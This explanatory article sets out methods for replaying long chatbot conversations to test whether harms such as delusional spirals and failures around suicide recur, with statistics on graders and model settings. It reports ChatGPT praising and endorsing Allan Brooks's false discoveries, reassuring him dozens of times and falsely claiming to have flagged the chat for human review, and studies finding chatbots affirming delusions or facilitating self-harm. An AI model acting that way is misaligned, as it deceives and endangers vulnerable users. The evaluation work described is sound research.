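# Replaying long chatbot conversations to test whether a harmful course recurs

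## Why investigators replay a conversation, and what a replay consists of

Replaying a chatbot conversation means giving a language model some or all of a past conversation and having it write the chatbot's side again. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, made by the company OpenAI, runs on one. Investigators replay conversations that ended in harm, such as a user developing a delusion or dying by suicide, to see whether the same system would take the same harmful course again. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, when users and bereaved families began to share complete chat logs with journalists and researchers.

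A log records one course of events. A careful reader can find the message in which the chatbot first endorsed a false belief, but cannot tell from the log whether it would have done so nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Investigators have to run the system again to estimate how often it would.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a business owner and father in Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts the conversation's length at more than a million words. It began after Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. He began to offer his own ideas, which ChatGPT praised, and they soon became a theory called "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT then claimed to have broken high-level encryption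 with it. If that were true, the world's computer networks were in danger, so Brooks tried to warn the authorities in Canada and the United States (Michigan Public, 2026). When no one responded, he began to have doubts.

Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check all along. Futurism, drawing on an investigation by The New York Times, reported that he asked for its honest opinion more than 50 times, at one point also asking whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." Kashmir Hill, one of the two Times reporters on the story, gave another example in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025). When Brooks objected that someone who had not finished high school could hardly be making such discoveries, ChatGPT answered that many people without a diploma had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

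Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the entire log. He found that after Brooks had realised what was going on and confronted ChatGPT, it told him repeatedly and falsely that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. The claim was convincing enough that Adler asked the company, which confirmed, as Nolan relates, that ChatGPT had no such ability. Investigators therefore have reason to replay a conversation rather than rely on asking the chatbot what went wrong, because it would generate its explanation the same way it generated the rest of the conversation. OpenAI also pointed out that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since changed how the product responds to people in distress, so anyone who reruns his conversation on a later version is testing a different system.

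### The newspaper's takeover test

Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman published the story in The New York Times in August 2025, under the headline "Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens." They ran a small replay for the story. They gave long excerpts of the conversation to two competing chatbots, the versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini available that summer, and had each take over from ChatGPT at several points. One point came just after Brooks wrote that he had never doubted "Lawrence", his name for ChatGPT, and that he had not eaten that day. Claude and Gemini carried on much as ChatGPT had.

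Yet a reply from Gemini had ended Brooks's delusion. In May, he described his findings to Gemini in a new conversation, and it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. The reply also said that his story showed how a language model can produce "highly convincing, yet ultimately false, narratives".

Hill and Freedman's explanation, in a passage that Longreads reprinted, is that Gemini received the whole fantastic scenario in the opening message, whereas ChatGPT had received it piece by piece over many messages. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told them that in a long conversation a chatbot can have trouble recognising that it has wandered into absurd territory. This explanation is probably right, but the two Gemini conversations differed in more than their history. In the takeover test, Gemini had to answer a convinced collaborator in the middle of the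 work, whereas Brooks had started a new conversation with a story he had begun to doubt. A cleaner test would put the doubting question at the end of the long history. Brooks had in effect done that with ChatGPT more than 50 times and had got reassurance. That favours the reporters' explanation, though the evidence comes from another company's model.

Claude and Gemini were each given a conversation that ChatGPT had already steered for days or weeks. Both kept to its course, which is evidence about how they continue such a conversation. The test could not show whether either would have reached the same place had it started from a question about pi.

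### How a chatbot arrives at its next reply

Each time a user sends a message to a chatbot, the service puts together a text that the underlying model reads from the beginning, rather than carrying over an impression of the conversation. The text normally contains the company's instructions to the model, which the user does not see, followed by the conversation so far. It may also contain other material. ChatGPT, for example, had received a memory update before Brooks's spiral that let it draw on his earlier conversations. The *prefix* is the conversation up to and including a chosen user message, and the *context* is everything the model reads before it replies, including the prefix.

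The text in a chatbot's context affects its replies, down to the spelling. At some point Brooks mistyped the name of his theory as "chromoarithmics", and ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment, although it had helped him choose the old one.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once a conversation exceeds the window, the service has to drop the older parts or replace them with a summary. A million words was far more than ChatGPT could read at once in May 2025, so its late replies to Brooks must have been based on only part of their conversation, and the log does not show which part.

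Chance enters next. The model does not compute one correct reply. For every possible next token it computes a probability, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole reply $r$, made up of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, after a context $c$ is therefore

$$P(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

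Suppose that after a certain question, the model has a 70% chance of opening its reply with "Yes" and otherwise usually opens with "No". The rest of the reply will usually justify whichever word came first, so two runs from an identical context can end in opposite advice. Investigators therefore generate many replies, because a single one is weak evidence.

Each reply then becomes part of the context for the next one, so a chance draw early on can affect everything after it. If ChatGPT had a 90% chance of reassuring Brooks each time he asked, regardless of its earlier answers, the chance of 50 reassurances in a row would be $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent. At 99% per request, it would be about 61%. An unbroken run like the one Brooks got therefore suggests either that ChatGPT was almost certain to reassure him from the start or that each reassurance made the next more likely. Investigators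 can't tell which from a log of one conversation alone, so they need to generate new replies from an early point and a late point in that conversation.

Both the chatbot and the user can change over a long conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety features can degrade as conversations grow long. Jiayi Geng and colleagues found in 2025 that models answered a moral dilemma quite differently, and used software tools differently, after ten rounds of discussion. Dohnány and colleagues, writing on chatbots and mental illness, describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the person's cognitive biases reinforce each other, and they built simulations in which beliefs escalate on both sides. A conversation's *trajectory* is its whole course, including how each side's messages shape the other's.

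### Three ways to run it again

An invented conversation of four messages is enough to show the options. A user writes that the neighbour's porch light flickers whenever they walk past. The chatbot replies that this could well be a signal. The user asks who the neighbour is signalling to, and the chatbot replies that it may be someone who is watching the house. These four messages make two *exchanges*, an exchange being one user message and the reply to it. (Many studies count in "turns", by which some mean a message and others an exchange.)

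In a *fixed-history replay*, the investigator keeps the recorded prefix unchanged and has the model write only the next reply. Here the model would receive the first three messages, including the old reply about a signal, and answer the question about who is on the other end. The newspaper's takeover test was a fixed-history replay that used other companies' models in place of ChatGPT.

In a *recorded-user replay* the investigator sends the user's recorded messages in their original order and lets the model write every reply anew. If the new first reply is that many porch lights have motion sensors, the next recorded message still asks who the neighbour is signalling to, even though a real person might no longer ask that.

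A *simulated-user replay* avoids that mismatch because a second language model or a person playing a role writes the user's side in response to the new replies. If the chatbot brings up motion sensors, the stand-in might write that the light stays dark when other people pass. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models this way, using an invented persona, in a study that 404 Media covered in 2026.

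| Kind of replay | First user message | First reply | Second user message | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history | recorded | recorded | recorded | new |
| Recorded-user | recorded | new | recorded | new |
| Simulated-user | recorded | new | new, from the stand-in | new |

The reply about motion sensors is a *divergence point*, the first new reply that differs from the recorded one in a way that could change what the user says next. A fixed-history replay stops before the user would have to respond to such a reply. The other two kinds of replay continue past it, and they differ in how they handle the user's side of the conversation.

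The same thing can be put in symbols. Let $u_k$ be the user's $k$-th message, $r_k$ the chatbot's reply to it, and $h_k$ everything that came before $u_k$. For a conversation of $n$ exchanges,

$$P(\text{conversation}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(u_k \mid h_k)\, P(r_k \mid h_k, u_k).$$

An investigator who still has the model and its settings can draw from the terms for $r_k$, which describe the chatbot, as often as the budget allows. No one can draw again from the terms for $u_k$, because they describe a particular person at a particular time. A fixed-history replay needs only one chatbot term, so the person doesn't enter the calculation. A recorded-user replay draws from all the chatbot terms but reuses the person's original messages whatever the chatbot says, and a simulated-user replay substitutes a guess at how the person would respond. Replays that come closer to a whole conversation therefore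 give results that depend more on an assumption about the user.

### How long the real conversations are

Sending a chatbot one worrying message and grading the answer is not an adequate substitute for replaying a long conversation. The best evidence on why is a collection of chat logs at Stanford University. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many of the participants came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to the press. One died by suicide. Because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm, the logs cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show what was said in these conversations.

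The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contains a large share of the messages. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and about 12% were with its successor, GPT-5. The researchers could not establish which model nine of the 19 participants had used, which makes it harder to replay those conversations on the same model.

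The team defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the whole collection. Its labels matched those of the majority of human readers on 77.9% of a test sample, so the percentages are approximate. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of flattery or affirmation. A short test might catch that, but other patterns appear only across several messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. These are correlations, and a user who is already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and stay longer. Moore and colleagues call for research that can establish causes,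 and suggest that their work could help others build tests that recreate these warning signs for new models. A replay is one way to investigate causes, since the investigator can change the chatbot's reply and keep everything before it the same.

The most dangerous moments are also rare. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, about one in every 3,100 user messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The people who wrote these messages often had an established relationship with the chatbot, and the model received that history as input when it replied. Typing one of the messages into an empty chat window would only show how a model responds without that history.

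Even replays that use real history usually include only part of it. *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of fixed-history tests that researchers made from the same logs, contains 589 different extracts averaging 18.6 messages each. An extract of that length provides far more context than a single message, but it is a very small part of what Brooks and ChatGPT had written to each other by the third week of May.

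## Choosing the question and defining the harmful outcome

When a chatbot conversation has ended badly, "Would it happen again?" can mean five different things. Would the chatbot write the same text? Would its next reply at a given moment be harmful? Would the conversation end badly if the user sent the same messages? Would it end badly if the user could react to the new replies? How often does this happen among everyone who uses the service? The answers can differ greatly, and the questions require different replays, so an investigator has to choose one before running anything.

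The answer to each question is a probability under different conditions. The recorded messages $u_k$, replies $r_k$ and history $h_k$ are as before. Let $R_k$ be a newly generated reply, $B$ the set of replies that count as harmful, and $M$ the model with its instructions and settings. Let $H$ equal 1 if a whole conversation meets the investigator's definition of a harmful outcome and 0 if it does not. For a user who reacts, the investigator also needs a starting point $s$ in the conversation and a rule $\pi$ for producing the user's messages.

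| Question | Probability | What is held fixed, besides $M$ | Replay that estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same text recur? | $P(R_1=r_1,\dots,R_n=r_n \mid u_1,\dots,u_n,M)$ | the user's messages | recorded-user, in principle |
| Is the next reply harmful? | $P(R_k \in B \mid h_k,u_k,M)$ | the whole prefix | fixed-history |
| Does it end badly if the user says the same things? | $P(H=1 \mid u_1,\dots,u_n,M)$ | the user's messages | recorded-user |
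| Does it end badly if the user reacts? | $P(H=1 \mid s,\pi,M)$ | the conversation up to $s$, and the rule for the user | simulated-user |
| How often does it happen across all users? | $P(H=1 \mid M)$ | nothing from the log | none: it takes a sample of the service's real conversations |

Checking whether the same text reappears is useless for testing whether a harm recurs. If a conversation contains 200 replies, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of essentially matching the original, the probability that all 200 match is $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. A harmless conversation about recipes would be just as unlikely to recur at that length, so a failure to reproduce the text is not evidence about the harm. The harm can also recur in different words, because a chatbot can tell someone that a false discovery is real in many ways, all of which matter.

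*DelusionEval* uses fixed-history tests, so it measures only the next reply. How often a model continues a harmful history can differ greatly from how often it would produce one. Suppose a chatbot endorses the user's delusion in 80% of its replies to a certain kind of history, but only one conversation in 20 reaches such a history. Then it would reach one and endorse the delusion in 4% of conversations. In a lawsuit over a user's death, the family's lawyer could accurately quote the 80% and the company's lawyer could accurately quote the 4%.

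Some studies keep the user's messages fixed and let the model write every reply. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers prepared the user's messages in advance and sent them to each model in order, adding each reply to the history. In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues did the same with messages written by clinicians, nearly always three per conversation. The users in both studies were invented, but the probability has the same form as in a replay of a recorded user's messages.

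A replay of one conversation cannot supply the rate across all users. That rate is a weighted sum over every situation $s$ in which people talk to the chatbot,

$$P(H=1 \mid M)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(H=1 \mid s,M),$$

and the replay estimates $P(H=1 \mid s,M)$ for a single $s$. The weights have to come from the company's usage data. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, quote OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. That gives an idea of the weight on one kind of situation, but says nothing about how ChatGPT replied.

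### An outcome that a transcript can show

The injury itself can't be the scored event, because a replay has nobody to injure. If the simulated user writes that it is about to hurt itself, that sentence comes from a model playing a persona. Even with a real person, whether a suicide attempt follows a conversation depends on much that isn't in the log. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) cite research in which clinicians predicted later attempts better than chance, but no method was precise enough to predict them for an individual. They therefore scored whether a chatbot recognised a risk that the user had expressed, asked about it and responded in proportion.

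The outcome has to be something the chatbot wrote or failed to write. Moore and colleagues, who labelled the Stanford logs, count a chatbot as endorsing a delusion when it endorses a belief that is physically, logically or socially implausible and appears to be sincere rather than metaphor or fiction. They began with 53 kinds of message and cut them to 28 as they repeatedly compared their own labels with a model's. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) scored each reply separately on how far it confirmed the delusion, how far it enabled harm or left harmful content unaddressed, and whether it directed the user to professional or social support. Separate scores are sensible because a reply can recommend a therapist and confirm the delusion in the same paragraph.

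Harmful omissions need to be defined more carefully than harmful statements. A chatbot can fail to discourage self-harm only when the user has said something that calls for it to do so, and the definition has to specify what qualifies. Bentley and colleagues included a "Not Relevant" rating for conversations in which the user said nothing to suggest a risk of suicide. Without that rating, conversations about unrelated topics, such as the weather, would have to be counted as failures or successes.

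### Single replies and whole conversations

Defining a harmful reply doesn't settle how many such replies make a conversation harmful. Suppose each reply in a 100-reply conversation has a 2% chance of endorsing a delusion, independently of the others. About 87% of such conversations will contain at least one reply that endorses a delusion, but fewer than one in 1,000 will contain three in a row.

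Replies in a real conversation are not independent. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of real delusional dialogues, found that the strongest influence in them was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. Three endorsements in a row should therefore be much more common than calculated, and they are a fair sign that the chatbot has settled into endorsing the delusion. The study also recommends testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. Classifying a whole conversation as harmful because of one bad reply would hide any later recovery.

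*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) counts the share of conversations with at least one violation. This is reasonable for its conversations, which run only two to five turns. Over several hundred exchanges, nearly every conversation might fail by this standard, including those in which the chatbot slipped once and corrected itself.

Rein and colleagues scored only the last reply, reasoning that something the chatbot offered earlier and then abandoned does not help the user. Giving credit for help at any point would have marked another 13.5% of their criteria as met. Their choice is debatable, since a crisis line's number may still be on the user's screen three messages later. In a replay of hundreds of messages, the result of scoring only the last reply would also depend heavily on where the investigator stopped.

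Another option is to average the scores for all the replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, used models to grade 810 simulated conversations, both exchange by exchange and as a whole. In these conversations of at most ten exchanges, the average score per exchange correlated closely (0.87) with the score for the whole conversation. But concerning behaviour tended to build up, and in some conversations it rose and then fell again. A conversation that escalates can have the same average as one that recovers, even though they end very differently. The stopping rule is also part of the outcome's definition, because the simulated conversations ended as soon as the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed, which ruled out any later recovery.

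For a long delusional conversation, the most useful outcome to test for seems to be several consecutive replies that endorse the delusion, such as three. A single slip would not count, and the result would not depend on the last message. Three is an arbitrary threshold, though, and an investigator may reasonably want a stricter rule for suicide, where even one reply that supplies a method is grave.

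### Why the definition comes before the runs

Someone who has already read the new conversations can nearly always find a definition that makes the rate look high or low. For example, Rein and colleagues found that when a model had fully recognised a crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help that clinicians had specified in 35.3% of conversations. In a closer look at 200 of these failures, the model offered the user no route to human help at all in only 5.5%. Under that narrower definition, the failure rate would be about 2%. Both definitions are defensible, so the choice has to be made before the results are known.

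Knowing how the original conversation went may also tempt the investigator to define the harmful outcome too narrowly or too broadly. An outcome such as "ChatGPT claims that chronoarithmics has broken encryption" would almost never recur, while "ChatGPT praises the user's idea" would recur almost every time. The investigator can guard against this by testing the draft definition before generating any replays, checking that the original conversation meets it and that ordinary conversations seldom do.

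The plan also has to specify how to score empty replies. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. They scored the empty replies as zero, whereas a test that looks only for harmful statements would have passed them. A usable plan specifies the behaviour, the cutoff, the counting rule, the maximum number of exchanges and the treatment of empty replies.

### Graders and their errors

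The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether a reply or conversation shows the harmful behaviour. Few investigators can pay clinicians to read thousands of replies, so most have a language model grade them and have people check a sample. In *DelusionEval*, for instance, GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, and a reply counted as showing the behaviour if its score reached a cutoff.

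Graders also differ in how much of the conversation they read. Aquilina and colleagues showed theirs up to three earlier turns. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* gave its graders a description of the user's situation instead of the history, so that earlier replies would not influence the judgement of the current one. That makes sense for single replies, but it is risky in a replay, because a reply such as "Yes, tonight is the right time" may be harmless or harmful depending on the earlier turns.

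A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. Call the sensitivity $a$, the specificity $b$ and the true rate of harmful replies $\theta$. The observed rate $p$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = a\theta + (1-b)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

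$$\theta = \frac{p+b-1}{a+b-1},$$

or, in words, observed rate plus specificity minus one, divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two people who published it in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, with both error rates estimated from a set of answers that people have labelled.

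Suppose a grader flags 12% of the replies in a replay, and that its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.90. The true rate is then

$$\theta = \frac{0.12+0.90-1}{0.80+0.90-1} = \frac{0.02}{0.70} \approx 0.029,$$

or about 3%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 29 are harmful and the grader catches 23 of them. It also flags 97 of the 971 harmless ones. Four flags in five are false alarms, although the grader is right about nine harmless replies in ten.

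When the behaviour is rare, nearly everything depends on the specificity. At 0.95 instead of 0.90, the same 12% would imply a true rate of about 9%. At 0.88 it would imply zero, and at anything lower the formula gives a negative number, which means that the assumed error rates do not fit the data. An investigator therefore has to know the specificity quite precisely. If $n$ is the number of graded replies, and people have labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless replies to estimate the error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

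$$\frac{1}{(a+b-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2a(1-a)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2b(1-b)}{m_0}\right].$$

With 1,000 graded replies and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the standard error in the example is 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3% estimate itself. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, so labelling more harmless replies would help far more than generating new ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3% tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

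For very rare behaviours, people can read everything the grader has flagged. Moore and colleagues did this and confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the grader missed.

The grader's error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the observed rate, whether that is the reply or the conversation. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in ten, and its errors are independent. If one flag is enough to count a conversation as harmful, a harmless conversation of 20 replies will be counted as harmful with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If the rule requires three flags in a row, the probability is under 2%. A specificity of 0.90 for replies is therefore little guide to the specificity for conversations unless the counting rule is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026),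 a study of model graders on the logs of automated transaction agents, warns against mixing the units. Its grader caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and reported no failures on one set of logs, so a rate near zero from such a grader is weak evidence that failures are rare.

Comparing two models is harder still, because a grader may be better at judging one than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The quantity $a+b-1$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both can make the worse model appear better. Replaying a conversation on the original model and its successor therefore requires human labels for replies from both.

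### How well model graders agree with clinicians

On conversations of moderate length, model graders now agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, each no longer than 20 exchanges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Four model graders identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings of high potential for harm, close to the sensitivity in the worked example. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. That difference is uncertain because there were 30 conversations from each model, but Fiedler warns about differences of this kind.

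Vowels and colleagues report a higher figure. Their grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items across 151 transcripts, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Much of this agreement comes from easy items, which nearly everyone answers the same way. Agreement was lower on the severity of suicide risk, where the grader matched the consensus 77.5% of the time and clinicians matched each other 65.7% of the time. These results don't make the model a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than another individual's opinion.

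Chance-corrected scores can mislead in the other direction when the behaviour is rare. Cohen's kappa, the usual one, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each flag 5% of replies, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone, and actual agreement of 93% gives a kappa of only 0.26. Rein and colleagues saw nearly this pattern when clinicians checked whether replies included a disclaimer: they agreed on 92.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.27. The same effect may explain part of the result in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where a model and two experts agreed on 78% to 87% of items but kappa stayed below 0.4. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report, and the correction needs them anyway.

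The question graders answer matters at least as much as who the graders are. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the general safety of 492 individual replies, and their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03. For specific yes-or-no criteria applied to the final replies in the same conversations, kappa was 0.64. The clinicians agreed well on whether a reply contained a crisis resource. They agreed less well on whether it had recognised the user's distress, because the instructions left unclear whether the reply had to name the distress or could simply act on it. A definition of "failing to discourage self-harm" is similarly unclear unless it specifies whether the chatbot must object outright.

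Better wording of the definition will not settle every disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy, but they differed on how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. The "true rate" in the correction formula is therefore the rate at which a particular panel would call the replies harmful, and another panel's rate might differ.

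All this evidence comes from conversations far shorter than Brooks's. Rein and colleagues collected 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and people found at least one violation in 18 of them, but the team left these conversations out when it checked its model graders against clinicians. An investigator who replays several hundred messages therefore can't use the sensitivity or specificity figures from these studies, and needs clinicians to label a sample of the replayed conversations at full length.

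## Rebuilding the original conditions and checking the match

Every rate a replay can estimate depends on $M$, the model with its instructions and settings, but a chat log contains almost no information about $M$. Investigators rarely use the product that the original user had. Pasting hundreds of messages into a chat window is slow, so most investigators use the company's *application programming interface* (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive its replies. The API leaves out much of what the company has built around the model in its chat product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out that the API and the chat product can differ in training, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters even when the company uses the same model name for both.

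### What shaped the replies besides the transcript

The first step is to identify the exact version of the model. OpenAI offers dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but also names such as chat-latest, which refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's changelog records an update to chat-latest on 7 October 2026, so the same request could reach different models on 6 and 8 October. A later version will usually make the original harm look rarer, because the company has had time to train the behaviour out, but it can also make the harm look more common. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it after a week, and a replay on that version would overstate the harm in a conversation from March.

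The next condition to rebuild is the *system prompt*, the company's hidden instructions to the model. Leaving it out makes the replay look worse than the product if the prompt told the model to suggest professional help, and probably makes it look better if the prompt told the model to be warm and match the user's tone. Investigators sometimes use a system prompt that has circulated online. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried this with five models, and the average gap between API and chat scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The circulated texts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the test questions were single messages with no history.

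Memory from other chats matters most for users like Brooks, who returned to the same chatbot day after day. A replay without it will probably understate the harm if the stored notes described the user as a gifted discoverer, and overstate it if they recorded a psychiatric diagnosis that would have made the model more careful. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to delusions but could not test this. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. Replaying that conversation properly would require the stored information.

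A replay may contain more of the conversation than the original model saw if the service had shortened the history. Suppose the service had dropped the first two weeks by the time the user asked for reassurance. Giving a newer model the whole log restores those two weeks. The shared delusion in them may raise the rate of harmful replies, but the sensible early exchanges may lower it. When nobody knows where the service cut the text, the best option is to try several cut-offs and report how much the result changes.

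Some services also send different messages to different models. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that API requests for GPT-4o are rerouted this way, so an API replay of a conversation from that period could overstate the harm. If the conversation took place before the change, adding such a router to the replay would understate the harm. Routing rules can be hard to guess from outside. When Pu and colleagues manually selected ChatGPT's health mode for 50 questions, it switched on for only 42, and the other eight were about someone else's health.

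Safety filters are separate programs that check messages and can block a reply. If the replay omits them, the investigator may count harmful replies that the user would never have seen. A filter added since the original conversation may block harmful replies that the user did see. The effect of tools such as web search is harder to predict, since a search can turn up a page that refutes the user's belief or one that supports it. Search results also change over time, so it is safest to give the model the original results if the log contains them.

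### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The last component is the sampling settings, above all the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the software draws it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at $T=1$ a reply opens with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. At $T=0.5$ the share of "Yes" rises to about 84%. As $T$ approaches zero it approaches 100%, and software that receives a temperature of zero simply takes the token with the highest score.

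An investigator who wants to measure the original rate of harm needs to replay the conversation at its original temperature. Temperature zero seems to remove chance from the replay, but it would turn a 70% risk into 100% and a 30% risk into zero.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably give the same text twice either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. Everything after that token may then change too.

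Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model, Qwen3-235B, gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were the same. Customers of a commercial API cannot make that change, and it would not help them estimate how often a harmful course recurs, because 1,000 identical replies provide no more information about that rate than one does.

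### The same named model through two interfaces

Kirgis and colleagues measured how much the product around a model can affect conversations about delusions. They took 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic ideas, home-made theories and similar subjects. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed that elevators were responding to their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and to follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but not to lead the way. The researchers tried every opening message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand, using temporary mode so that earlier chats could not affect the replies.

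Two assistants then marked every instance of eight behaviours in each reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average total strength per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| All four negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
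| All four positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o's score for referring the user to help was about 40 times higher in ChatGPT than through the API. Someone who tested it only through the API would have concluded that it almost never suggested help, which was not true of ChatGPT, the product people were using. The factor of 40 is very imprecise, because the API score is close to zero and the ChatGPT score has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. Still, the two assistants agreed more closely on help referral than on any other behaviour, and GPT-4o also reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly through the API.

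For GPT-5, by contrast, the API version looked somewhat better than the product. Chance could produce that difference with 14 conversations in each group. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that the API always exaggerates harm.

The gap between ChatGPT and the API in how much GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated also narrowed gradually, closing after about 15 exchanges. In ChatGPT, its referrals to help peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined. One assistant described a conversation in which it recommended professional help early on and began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh exchange. As a conversation grows, it may come to affect the replies more than whatever differs at the start. If so, API replays from late in a long conversation are more reliable than replays from its beginning, but this study is too small to settle that and stops at 20 exchanges.

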